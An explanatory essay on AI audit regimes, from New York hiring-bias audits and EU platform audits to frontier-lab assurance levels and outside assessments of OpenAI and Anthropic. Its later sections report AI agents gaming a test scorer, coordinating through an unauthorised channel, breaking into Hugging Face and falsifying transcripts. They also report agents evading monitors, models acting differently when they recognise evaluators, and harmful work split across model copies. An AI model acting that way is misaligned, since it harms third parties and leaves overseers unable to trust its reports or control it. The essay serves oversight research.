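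Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer and found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. An industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. The gap between these figures overstates the number of missing audits, because tracking software is a broader category than decision tools and many large companies may not hire in New York. Even so, it is very unlikely that only 2% of these companies need an audit.

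The employers that publish their audits may not be typical. Wright and colleagues found that nearly all the impact ratios in published reports were above 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study by some of the same researchers thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that line. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a reason to withhold a low ratio, since posting it gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue. The city's fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but a federal discrimination case could cost far more.

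In the later study, Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of 116 audits. This does not necessarily contradict the student survey, because each audit contains many ratios, and half the audits can include a low one even if low ratios are rare overall. Gerchick's collection also runs to November 2024, a year later than the survey. Neither group could examine audits that employers did not publish.

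### Auditors fill the gaps in the rules

The rules tell auditors what to calculate, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that they do not settle how an auditor gets access to the software, which evidence to collect or how to interpret it. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had not established an effective auditing regime. The law did not clearly define terms such as "independent auditor", so auditors, software vendors and employers worked out in practice what it meant.

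The published reports vary accordingly. The impact ratio divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate, so it should never exceed 1, yet Gerchick and colleagues found ratios above 1 in 54% of the audits. Auditors had apparently disagreed about which groups to include in the comparison. The rules let auditors use test data when an employer has too few real applicants, and 16% of the audit reports relied on it. In one, the auditor had produced the scores with a random number generator, so the audit provided no evidence about the software.

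Most audits used real data, but an auditor may pool the records of several employers that use the same product, so a reader cannot tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted the report. Employers usually rent the software from a vendor, but the law places its duties on the employer. Neither the employer nor its auditor normally has direct access to the vendor's training data or the inner workings of its model, so it may be that no one involved can find out why a ratio is low.

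### A regulator that waited for complaints

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, reported on how the department had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The auditors judged enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). They called the city's 311 hotline posing as people with complaints about hiring software, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

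The Comptroller's auditors also repeated the department's review of the published audits of 32 companies. The department had identified one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors identified at least 17 potential problems with the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the bias auditors, the data and the way companies had posted the results. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook for the review or asked the city's technology office for help.

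The choice of companies was also a weakness. Timko and Schmidt explain that the 32 names came from lists of published audits compiled at Cornell and the ACLU. The department was therefore looking for violations only among companies that had at least tried to comply, which left out any that had ignored the law completely.

The department received very few complaints, but National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) notes that the department never checked whether its complaint system was picking up the problems. A rejected candidate is unlikely to know that software played a part, let alone whether it was audited, so few complaints would be expected even if many employers broke the law.

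The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It agreed to 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without complaints. Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting, sells Local Law 144 audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but their account of the findings matches the two legal briefings.

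Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller's auditors concluded that the law allowed proactive enforcement and that the department rarely tried it. A city that wants proactive investigations should write that power into the law.

According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), the department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. In autumn 2026 it issued a policy statement warning companies about harmful uses of algorithms. Its most prominent cases so far, against the delivery companies DoorDash and Motoclick, have been about workers' pay. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

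### Europe's audits of the largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act avoids New York's problem with coverage because the European Commission designates which platforms and search engines are "very large", meaning they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A designated company can challenge the designation in court, but it cannot exempt itself from the law.

Article 37 of the act requires each of these companies to pay for a yearly independent audit of its compliance with its obligations, from content moderation to the assessment of wider risks to society. The company must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises, and answer questions. The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". According to the text in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, an auditor whose opinion is not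 positive must recommend specific measures and a timetable for them. An auditor who could not examine something must explain why. New York's auditors, by contrast, report numbers and do not have to give an opinion.

The European auditors were willing to criticise the platforms. In Compact's *From regulation to reality*, staff of the accounting firm KPMG counted negative overall reports for 18 of the 19 platforms in the first round. Opinions on individual obligations were much more favourable, because a platform can meet most of its obligations and still fail overall. KPMG (2026) found that 72% of first-round opinions were positive, 17% positive with comments and 11% negative. In the second round, which platforms published in November 2025, the shares were 79%, 15% and 6%. KPMG also reported that content moderation drew the most negative opinions in that round.

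The fall in negative opinions could mean that platforms fixed what the auditors had found, that auditors became more lenient, or that companies picked different auditors. The percentages also seem to leave out "disclaimers of opinion", where an auditor declines to reach a conclusion, because the three shares add up to 100% in both rounds. According to KPMG (2025), some auditors issued disclaimers in the first round. If an auditor declines to judge an obligation that would otherwise have earned a negative opinion, the published trend improves even if the platform has changed nothing.

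Auditors have particular difficulty with the duty to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content and harm to elections or human rights, because no accounting rule defines how much harm is acceptable. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) reports that the audits disclosed some compliance benchmarks that the platforms had defined themselves. It regards the disclosure as useful because outsiders can see the benchmarks and dispute them, but platforms will find it easier to pass an audit if they define the benchmarks.

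Better methods exist for parts of this work. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) examines how auditors could use sampling and legal analysis of content. For example, to check a platform's claim that it removes most illegal posts, an auditor could have lawyers classify a random sample of posts. That would cost more than reading the platform's policies, but it would produce a figure that another auditor could try to reproduce.

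### When the auditor and the Commission look at the same platform

The Commission investigates platforms itself, so outsiders can compare its concerns with the auditors' opinions. The two overlapped in the case of X, formerly Twitter. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reports that X's auditor, FTI Consulting, gave unfavourable opinions on obligations the Commission was already investigating. FTI was more critical than other platforms' auditors. According to the same account, X then hired a different firm, BDO, instead of working to carry out FTI's recommendations.

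The example is evidence that audits can find problems. An outside firm, paid by the platform, criticised it on matters that also worried the regulator, and the public could read the opinion. But replacing the auditor was easier than acting on its advice, which shows how weak the pressure to respond can be. A company may have good reasons to change auditors, such as cost or expertise, so one change proves little about motive. A regulator could still ask why whenever a company replaces its auditor soon after a negative opinion.

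The European Commission's investigations can also make audits less informative. KPMG (2026) notes that they constrained the overall conclusions in the second round. If auditors say little about an obligation because a case is pending, the audit is least informative about the conduct the regulator most suspects. The Commission describes independent audits as "an important tool" of supervision. For audits to serve that purpose when a case is pending, auditors would have to report the facts they had gathered, even where they left the legal conclusion to the Commission.

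### What early audits leave behind

Audit mandates can be defended even if the first audits were poor. Wright and colleagues, despite their criticism, argue that New York's law has begun to build the capacity that later enforcement needs. It makes employers measure what their software does and discuss whether they need it. One employer told the researchers that it used decision tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. It is unclear whether candidates benefited, because the recruiters who replaced the software may be just as biased and nobody audits them.

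The law also created work for people who develop audit methods. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, collected published audits, identified good practices and built software to automate the required tests. They drew on this work to suggest improvements for other cities and states, such as in data quality and the choice of metrics. Their company, Eticas.ai, sells this kind of service, but independent researchers also found most of the problems they raise.

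Publication is probably the best argument for starting early. Gerchick and colleagues could expose random test scores and missing data only because employers had to post their results, and the Comptroller could check the department's work against the same reports. Still, the researchers spent hundreds of hours finding the reports, because the city keeps no central collection and some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address.

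An audit that helps develop auditing methods can still mislead the people who rely on it in the meantime. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free from any bias, although the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. Not all lawmakers elsewhere have copied New York's audit requirement. Connecticut's SB5, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from New York's law but requires employers to disclose their use of decision tools, not to audit them.

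### Which faults Illinois has repeated

Illinois has avoided the worst of New York's problems with coverage. Its audit requirement depends on computing operations and revenue, which are less open to interpretation than New York's test of whether software "substantially assists" a decision. Because the Illinois law covers so few companies, a missing report should be easy to notice. But training records are private, so officials would have to rely on a company's own figures to decide whether a model near the threshold counted.

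The Illinois reports will also be easier to find, and officials will be able to read them without waiting for a complaint because the state receives copies. They will still have to read them critically, which New York's regulator failed to do with 32 reports. The state could hire technical experts before the first reports arrive in 2028 and have them repeat part of an auditor's work on a sample of claims.

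Illinois auditors will examine conduct across a whole safety framework, so they are less likely than New York's to miss a problem because the law specified the wrong metric. But the Illinois law shares two faults with the earlier mandates: developers can set their own pass marks, as some European platforms did, and auditors have no detailed standard to follow, as in New York.

In New York, an employer with a bad audit result gains by keeping it off its website. But an Illinois developer that withholds its report breaks the law, so a developer that fears a bad result has more reason to promise little in its framework than to hide the report.

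## How much can an auditor learn at each level of access?

New York's bias auditors usually could not see the inner workings of the hiring software, so they could report a low ratio but not explain it. An auditor of a frontier developer faces a similar limit if the company offers only an account on its chatbot. The auditor can learn what the chatbot does, but almost nothing about who approved it or what else the company is running.

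In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels for audits. At each higher level the auditor sees more, usually stays longer and takes less on trust. The group recommended Level 1 as a minimum for every frontier developer and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, published the proposal as he launched AVERI, an institute that promotes independent AI audits. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, AVERI's funders include employees of leading AI companies and the AI Underwriting Company, which has proposed an insurance standard that takes audits into account. The underwriting company may therefore gain if audits spread.

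### The four levels

A Level 1 audit lasts from a few weeks to a few months and covers one AI system. The auditor sends questions and tasks to several versions of the model through an ordinary software interface, and can switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The company supplies an organisation chart, a few internal documents and written statements about how it trained the model, and the auditor interviews some key staff. An audit at this level can reveal obvious conflicts between the company's policy and its paperwork, and dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, such as writing working attack code.

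At Level 1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. But the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value, and so cannot tell whether staff do what the documents describe, whether the company has other systems it did not mention, or whether someone is hiding a bad result. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a Level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000. They concede that some professions would not call this work an audit, and The Decoder notes that it roughly matches what outside testers already did when the proposal appeared.

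A Level 2 audit takes months and extends to the company's wider practices. The auditor sees part of the model's internal workings, samples of training and testing logs, and records of how the company divides its computing power. The company also hands over its safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The auditor reads records of decisions and past incidents, interviews people in several departments, and repeats some of the company's tests.

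An auditor with Level 2 access can find carelessness, basic security failures, selective reporting of good test results, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined. The auditor still assumes that those areas resemble the rest of the company and that nobody is deceiving the auditor, and would probably miss long-running concealment or an unlisted training run. A Level 2 audit might cost $1 million or more. Brundage and colleagues treat it as equivalent to reasonable assurance in accounting.

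At Level 3 the lead auditor stays for several years, with specialist subcontractors and full access to every model, including its weights. The auditors can examine any system or decision, review major training runs and releases as they happen, and use automated monitoring to detect changes. Someone other than the company pays them, and an oversight body receives their unredacted reports. They should find most of what a company conceals, including large undisclosed training runs if its computing records are sound. They still have to assume that their monitoring works as intended and that at least one auditor is honest and competent.

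At Level 4 the auditors assume that the company will cheat whenever it can. Several independently chosen teams inspect sites at short notice and dismantle hardware samples to look for tampering. Cryptography protects logs against alteration, and whistleblowers can earn rewards for revealing unaccounted-for computing power. Brundage and colleagues borrowed this standard from arms control and think that the United States and China might need it to check each other's safety commitments. Auditors could still miss a method of evasion that nobody had imagined.

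Levels 3 and 4 would each cost several million dollars a year, though all the cost estimates are very uncertain. Brundage and colleagues thought Level 3 might become possible in early 2027 and Level 4 late that year, if companies and funders invested heavily soon.

The Illinois act does not specify a level of access, but it requires a statement on substantial compliance. This suggests that auditors need at least Level 2, since an auditor at Level 1 would largely be repeating the company's account.

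### Right about a part, wrong about the company

An auditor can reach a correct conclusion about one system and still mislead people about the company that built it. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. It often happens unintentionally, because auditors tend to examine whatever is easiest to see. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that badly designed outside assessments could easily miss the most important sources of risk. An abstraction error can happen in at least four ways, and each example below is invented.

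An auditor might examine only a company's best-behaved system. Suppose an auditor tests the public chatbot and finds that its filters work well, while engineers inside the company use an unfiltered version that can change code on the company's servers. The report on the chatbot is accurate, but readers would be wrong to treat it as a verdict on the whole company. The auditor needs a list of all the company's models, should choose among them based on risk rather than fame, and should say which ones the audit left out.

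A company may change an AI system's settings after an audit. For example, in March an auditor might test an assistant that can only answer questions, and in May the company might connect it to customers' email and loosen a filter. The underlying model is the same, but the assistant can now forward a private message to a stranger. An auditor can guard against this by stating which model version, filters and tools the conclusion depends on. Brundage and colleagues want the assurance to lapse, or fall to a lower level, when any of these changes materially.

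A model that seems safe when audited alone may be unsafe as part of a product. For example, an auditor might find that a model refuses to plan a break-in to a computer network, but the company might then sell a product that divides each job among several copies of the model. One copy lists the software on a network, another looks up known flaws in it, and a third writes a script that exploits one of them. Each request looks like routine security work, so no copy refuses. Brundage and colleagues note that academics have shown how people can split harmful work into innocent-looking pieces across several accounts, and that real cases have since come to light. Testing a model alone can also overstate its risk, because a model that looks alarming may be low-risk inside a well-controlled product.

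A company with strong product security may still have weak internal security. Its auditor might approve the way it checks customers' identities, limits their use of the model and watches for abuse, while hundreds of employees and contractors can copy the model's weights from an internal store. A thief who takes the weights can run the model without identity checks, usage limits, filters or monitoring. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have stolen research secrets from at least two frontier developers. To judge the risk of theft, an auditor has to look at the places where the company trains models and stores weights.

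### What a sample can miss

Auditors can rarely read every decision a company makes, so they examine a sample. Suppose a developer makes several thousand release decisions in a year, counting every update, new tool and customer version, and 2% of them break its own rules. An auditor who checks 60 decisions chosen at random has about a 30% chance (0.98⁶⁰) of finding no violations.

If a company breaks its rules in 2% of its decisions, an auditor must check at least 149 decisions to have a 95% chance of finding a violation, because 149 is the smallest n for which 0.98ⁿ is below 0.05. By the same arithmetic, an auditor who checks 60 decisions and finds no violation can be 95% confident only that the company breaks its rules less than about 5% of the time.

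The figures improve slightly when the company makes fewer decisions. If it made 200 and four broke the rules, a sample of 60 would miss all four about 24% of the time, and the auditor would need to read 105 for a 95% chance of finding one. But if only one of the 200 broke the rules, a sample of 60 would miss it 70% of the time. A single violation can matter a great deal if it concerns the company's most dangerous model. The auditor should therefore read every decision about the most capable models and every exception managers granted to a safety rule, and sample the rest at random.

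An auditor who samples a company's records will miss any decision that nobody recorded, such as a release that a manager approved by phone. To find such releases, the auditor needs a list from an independent source, such as a log of the model versions that ran on the company's servers, and can then look for versions with no matching approval. Compute accounting can help find unreported training runs in the same way, by comparing the company's total computing capacity with the work it reports. Either comparison is of little use if the same manager supplies both sets of records.

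### Gathering evidence about governance

The most direct method is to follow one release through the company's records. Suppose a policy requires staff to test each new model for biological risks, a safety officer to approve the results, and the board to hear about any score above a set threshold. The auditor picks a release and collects the raw results, the summary the officer received, the signed approval, the board's papers and the server log that shows when the model went live. The dates show whether the tests finished before the officer signed. Comparing the raw results with the summary and the board's papers shows whether staff omitted a bad score from either.

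The auditor should then pick a model that is already running and look for its paperwork. Starting from the company's records tests whether staff followed the rules only in the cases they recorded, so this second check can reveal a model that bypassed the rules altogether. The auditor should also treat signatures with some scepticism. If the officer received a 300-page file twenty minutes before approving it, the control probably did not work in practice, even though the file was signed.

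Rerunning a sample of the company's own tests, with the same model version and instructions, helps show whether it reported the scores fairly. The auditor should also ask for the results of every run, since a company that ran a test ten times and published only the safest score would pass a check of that one score. Small differences in set-up can change the scores, so a mismatch is a reason to ask questions, not proof of dishonesty. A weak test can give reassuring scores both times, so the auditor also needs freedom to design new tests.

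Maurice Chiodo, a University of Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, tells Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that documents rarely explain why people acted as they did. He argues that auditors primarily need access to people, and that an auditor with a million documents can achieve no more than one with none. A staff member can tell the auditor which documents matter, or mention a dispute that nobody wrote down.

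The auditor should choose whom to interview and speak to them without their managers present. Brundage and colleagues cite Boeing, where some employees certified aircraft on behalf of the US aviation regulator. In internal surveys, 39% of them perceived undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. Employees with such fears are unlikely to speak freely in front of their boss. The auditor can ask a tester, the tester's manager and the safety officer the same question, and investigate where their answers differ. People's recollections can be wrong or self-serving, so the auditor should look for an email or log entry that supports an accusation before reporting it.

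The auditor also has to check that customers are using the model the company submitted for audit. During the audit, the auditor can record how often the model gives each answer to a fixed set of questions. Later, the auditor sends the same questions to the public product from an ordinary account and compares the frequencies. A clear difference suggests that the company has changed the model or its settings, though the reason may be harmless. Outside testers have found that companies sometimes substitute a compressed or weaker version without notice when demand is high. Researchers do not yet know how reliably this comparison detects altered weights, and have done little work on whether it would reveal a new filter or a change to the model's standing instructions.

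### Access without leaks

Developers have good reasons to protect what auditors want to see. Leaked weights could let a rival or a criminal run the model, and test records may contain details that help someone build a weapon. Companies already share sensitive material in other settings. During a merger, for example, each side may let a separate "clean team" read confidential files in an isolated workspace, and keep that team out of decisions in which the knowledge would give an unfair advantage.

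An AI company can use similar arrangements. It can give auditors monitored laptops or have them work on its premises, and divide the most sensitive material among several auditors so that no one person sees all of it. Contracts can make auditors liable for breaches, and professional bodies can punish those who mishandle secrets. Some of these restrictions slow the work, as the Illinois act's limits on copying and note-taking may do, but the auditor can still see the evidence.

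Auditors also need to keep their tests secret, because a company that can watch them can train its next model to pass. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's questions and results without consent, but report that companies often decline to rule out training on them. Special hardware may eventually protect both the company's secrets and the auditor's. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on tests inside secure enclaves, which are sealed areas of a chip that hide data from the machine's operator. So far they have used only small models that are not in commercial use.

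Even with secure access, an auditor may face limits on what it can publish. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the company and publish their findings. Anthropic would keep the right to redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but could not remove findings merely because they were unfavourable. Chiodo told Krywko that a company that reserves such a right has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That seems too strong, since publishing some findings would help attackers. A better safeguard is to let the auditor read the full text and state publicly whether each redaction was justified.

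A company may also refuse access. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse conclusion when the company gives no adequate reason, as financial auditors already can. Without such a rule, a company could hide its worst records and still receive a clean report on the others.

### Which failures each level can reveal

Matching levels to governance failures in this table involves some judgement, because Brundage and colleagues do not sort their levels by the five kinds of failure described earlier.

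| Kind of failure | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff break a stated policy | Only if the company's own documents show it | Yes, in the cases sampled | Yes, in most cases | Yes, even if staff try to hide it |
| A control is missing or faulty | Basic faults in a model's safeguards | Yes, in the controls tested | Yes, with continuous monitoring | Yes, including most deliberate tampering |
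| Someone withholds information | Unlikely | Sometimes, if the auditor sees both the testers' and the board's files | Usually | Very likely |
| A private interest distorts a decision | Unlikely | Only if the auditor asks for financial disclosures | Only if the auditor asks for financial disclosures | Only if the auditor asks for financial disclosures |
| The company hides an activity | No | Unlikely | Large training runs, if computing records are reliable | Fairly small training runs too |

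Deeper technical access does little to expose executives' private interests. Brundage and colleagues list the kinds of information auditors might use, from model weights to board minutes, but the list omits executives' shareholdings and outside jobs. An auditor at Level 3 could ask for whatever disclosures the company holds, but those contain only what the executives chose to declare. Someone with legal power to obtain bank or share records would have a better chance of finding undeclared interests.

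Auditors' ability to detect hidden activity improves most between Levels 2 and 3. A lawmaker who mainly wants companies to keep their promises could reasonably settle for Level 2, but one who worries that a company is hiding a model needs Level 3. When Brundage and colleagues wrote, companies and auditors had not yet shown that Level 3 was workable.

### Cost, leaks and methods that age

The fees look small compared with the companies' revenue. A Level 3 audit at $5 million a year would cost a developer just above the Illinois revenue threshold 1% of its annual revenue. But even a $1 million audit costs as much as the largest Illinois fine for a first violation, so a company that considered only these figures would have little reason to pay for a thorough audit if a cheaper one might satisfy the law.

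Qualified people may be harder to find than money. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because nobody can audit work they do not understand. Few organisations have specialists in all of biology, chip security and model training, so a lead auditor would have to bring them together from several firms. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to put California's frontier AI law into practice, concludes that the state still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. A sudden demand for Level 3 audits would probably produce many reports labelled Level 3 without the work that level requires.

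Even a Level 2 audit could have this problem if companies choose both the auditor and the level. Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, argues that competing auditors will put speed and cost ahead of safety. He compares them to the credit-rating agencies that gave top marks to risky packages of loans before the 2008 crash, when a bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to another. AI companies would have a similar incentive to buy the cheapest audit and advertise that they had passed. Lawmakers can reduce the problem by setting a minimum level and requiring auditors to state the level used in their published conclusions.

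Deeper access also increases the risk of leaks, because more people see the company's secrets and one auditor may work for several rivals. The risk depends partly on where the work takes place. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, argues that outsiders who work inside a company with employee-like access can investigate more deeply under stronger security controls. For example, they need not take files away if the company lets them read everything on its own machines. But auditors who share an office and a social life with staff may find it harder to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, a law professor who also spoke to Krywko, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

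The most serious technical objection is that test methods go out of date. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, reported that frontier models behaved differently on the same tasks when only the user's apparent identity changed. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people who seemed to work at AI labs. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that newer models no longer do this, and that the field does not know how to solve the problem.

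A model that behaves better in front of an auditor could pass a test and then act differently with customers. Chiodo proposes sampling the model's behaviour when it has no sign that anyone is checking. Steinhardt doubts that human review of random conversations is enough, because it does not let anyone anticipate new problems. An auditor could use sampled conversations to check the model's current behaviour and designed tests to look for dangers that have not yet appeared.

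This objection weakens evidence about models much more than evidence about governance. An approval dated before testing ended breaks the company's rule however clever the model is, and a tester can still describe pressure from a manager. Auditors need to check the records often, because a company may replace its models several times between yearly audits. GovAI recommends continuous assessment and detailed public reports at least every quarter, starting with the company's internal use of AI: how it monitors its AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models behave as intended.

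## What have outside assessors found inside AI companies?

The non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) did much of the outside assessment inside frontier developers in 2026. Its staff and a few researchers from other groups found controls at OpenAI and Anthropic that did not work as intended. In one case they reconstructed how hundreds of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of a test and attacked another company. The developers invited these assessors in and decided most of what they could examine. The assessors published far more about faulty controls than about which managers knew of the faults.

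### Reviewing the company's own argument

Anthropic writes risk reports to assess whether its models could cause a catastrophe. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, in which the model would secretly work against the people who run it. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and other internal material. METR reviewed versions dated February 11 and March 3, and published both reviews with an appendix on how they differ.

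METR first tried this method in October 2025, when it reviewed a pilot sabotage report and agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk. Anthropic showed METR a draft review by an internal team, samples of test data, and the evidence behind an earlier conclusion that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed one of the company's thresholds for autonomous ability. METR also asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions that METR's judgement would most depend on. METR could not publish the answers at the time.

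In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about models that automate research and development. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) draws on five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark wherever a conclusion rested on non-public evidence.

These reviews test a company's reasoning more than its conduct. A reviewer who has read the missing passages can judge whether they would change a reader's mind, and can find weak steps in the argument by asking good questions. But Anthropic assembled the file, so if a manager had kept a tester's warning out of it, METR would probably not have known to ask. The checklist has a similar weakness, because the company confirms its own assumptions.

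METR also tried assessing whole companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw "chain of thought" (the reasoning a model writes out as it works), and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public details METR could disclose. According to The Decoder, the public report still documented dozens of incidents in which agents misbehaved, across all the major AI companies.

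### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test, intending each to work alone. Many found a way to exchange messages, and several hundred of them went on to break into Hugging Face.

OpenAI asked outsiders to examine what its agents had done. METR had publicly called for such investigations on July 28. The next evening, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR began work at OpenAI's offices with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on August 26, describes their investigation. They had planned a two-day visit, but OpenAI invited them back for two more days after they questioned in their first report how it had put the data together. After they pointed out in their second report that the data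 was incomplete, OpenAI invited them again and gave them a fuller set.

By the end, the assessors had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could get passing scores on tasks that errors in the test had made impossible.

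The first finding for an auditor is that the agents were not isolated from one another. OpenAI had a rule that they should work separately but no working control to enforce it. The agents communicated through a shared internal service whose design, as METR understood it, did not keep users apart. An outside check before July might have caught this by asking how OpenAI knew the agents were separate and then testing the answer.

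The findings on monitoring are less complete. The agents sent their first message on the evening of July 8 and attacked on July 11, so they coordinated for more than two days while OpenAI launched more of them. Many runs ended early on July 12, but the investigators did not know whether a safeguard stopped them or they ended on their own. METR also did not report when OpenAI's staff noticed, because the agreed scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation. Its findings therefore do not include the time to detection, which is one of the most useful measures of a company's oversight.

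The investigators also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The IAASB's rules normally allow auditors to presume that documents are genuine. When AI agents can alter the record of their own work, an auditor cannot presume this and needs a second record that the agents cannot access. METR argued in October 2026 that companies should protect the tools they use to observe AI systems as critical security infrastructure, according to its list of publications.

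### How far the investigators could see

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, or the company's plans for fixing the problems. The investigators therefore had little basis for judging whether managers had missed a warning. In a lawsuit in November, California's attorney general called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, a claim that an investigation of a single incident could not test.

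There was so much data that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They learned only on their third visit that a word they had taken for a project phase was an agent's name. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at about $400,000. Brundage and colleagues expect a whole Level 1 audit to cost about as much as the computing for this one incident.

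OpenAI could redact any non-public information. It allowed the published report to include 30 direct excerpts from the agents' raw reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. The investigators also changed some of the draft's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They state at the start of the report that, apart from the redactions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

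METR acknowledges that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. An auditor that companies were legally required to admit would have less reason to worry about this. On the evidence, METR's report is a reliable account of what the agents did in the period covered, but it is not an audit of how OpenAI ran its tests or responded to the attack.

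### Testing OpenAI's monitors

On July 21, before the Hugging Face investigation began, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a different exercise. The two researchers spent three weeks testing the system that monitors the company's internal agents. A METR employee had done similar work at Anthropic earlier in the year and found several new vulnerabilities there.

At OpenAI, the two researchers could read internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them, and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the premises. They found several new weaknesses through which agents could have avoided monitoring or exceeded their permissions. They also estimated that only about 75% to 94% of the internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's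 internal monitoring system*, a Reuters report. The monitors could not have checked the other 6% to 25%. The estimate describes the system on July 21 or earlier, and OpenAI was already expanding the system during the visit.

The researchers finished on August 11 and gave OpenAI a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary on October 22, ten weeks later. CNA reports that OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary and that, unlike in some earlier evaluations, the researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. The researchers expected more transparency in future work. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* adds that the pilot was not meant to give the public a full view of the monitoring system.

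OpenAI said it had since fixed every vulnerability affecting its deployed safeguards, but METR and Redwood Research had not checked the fixes. Whether the fixes work is the most important question after a test of this kind, and people outside the company have only its word for it. A short return visit could have settled the question.

Gaps in monitoring can also come to light without an outside assessor. To its credit, Anthropic disclosed in a risk report that its filters against help with biological and chemical weapons had not run for almost a year, from May 2025 to April 2026, on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. The gap covered about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The same setting turned off both the filters and the logging. An auditor who sampled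 flagged conversations would have found nothing wrong, because none of this traffic had been flagged.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On September 12, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems, matching a pledge from Anthropic. Less than a month later, three OpenAI safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, announced that the company had fired them.

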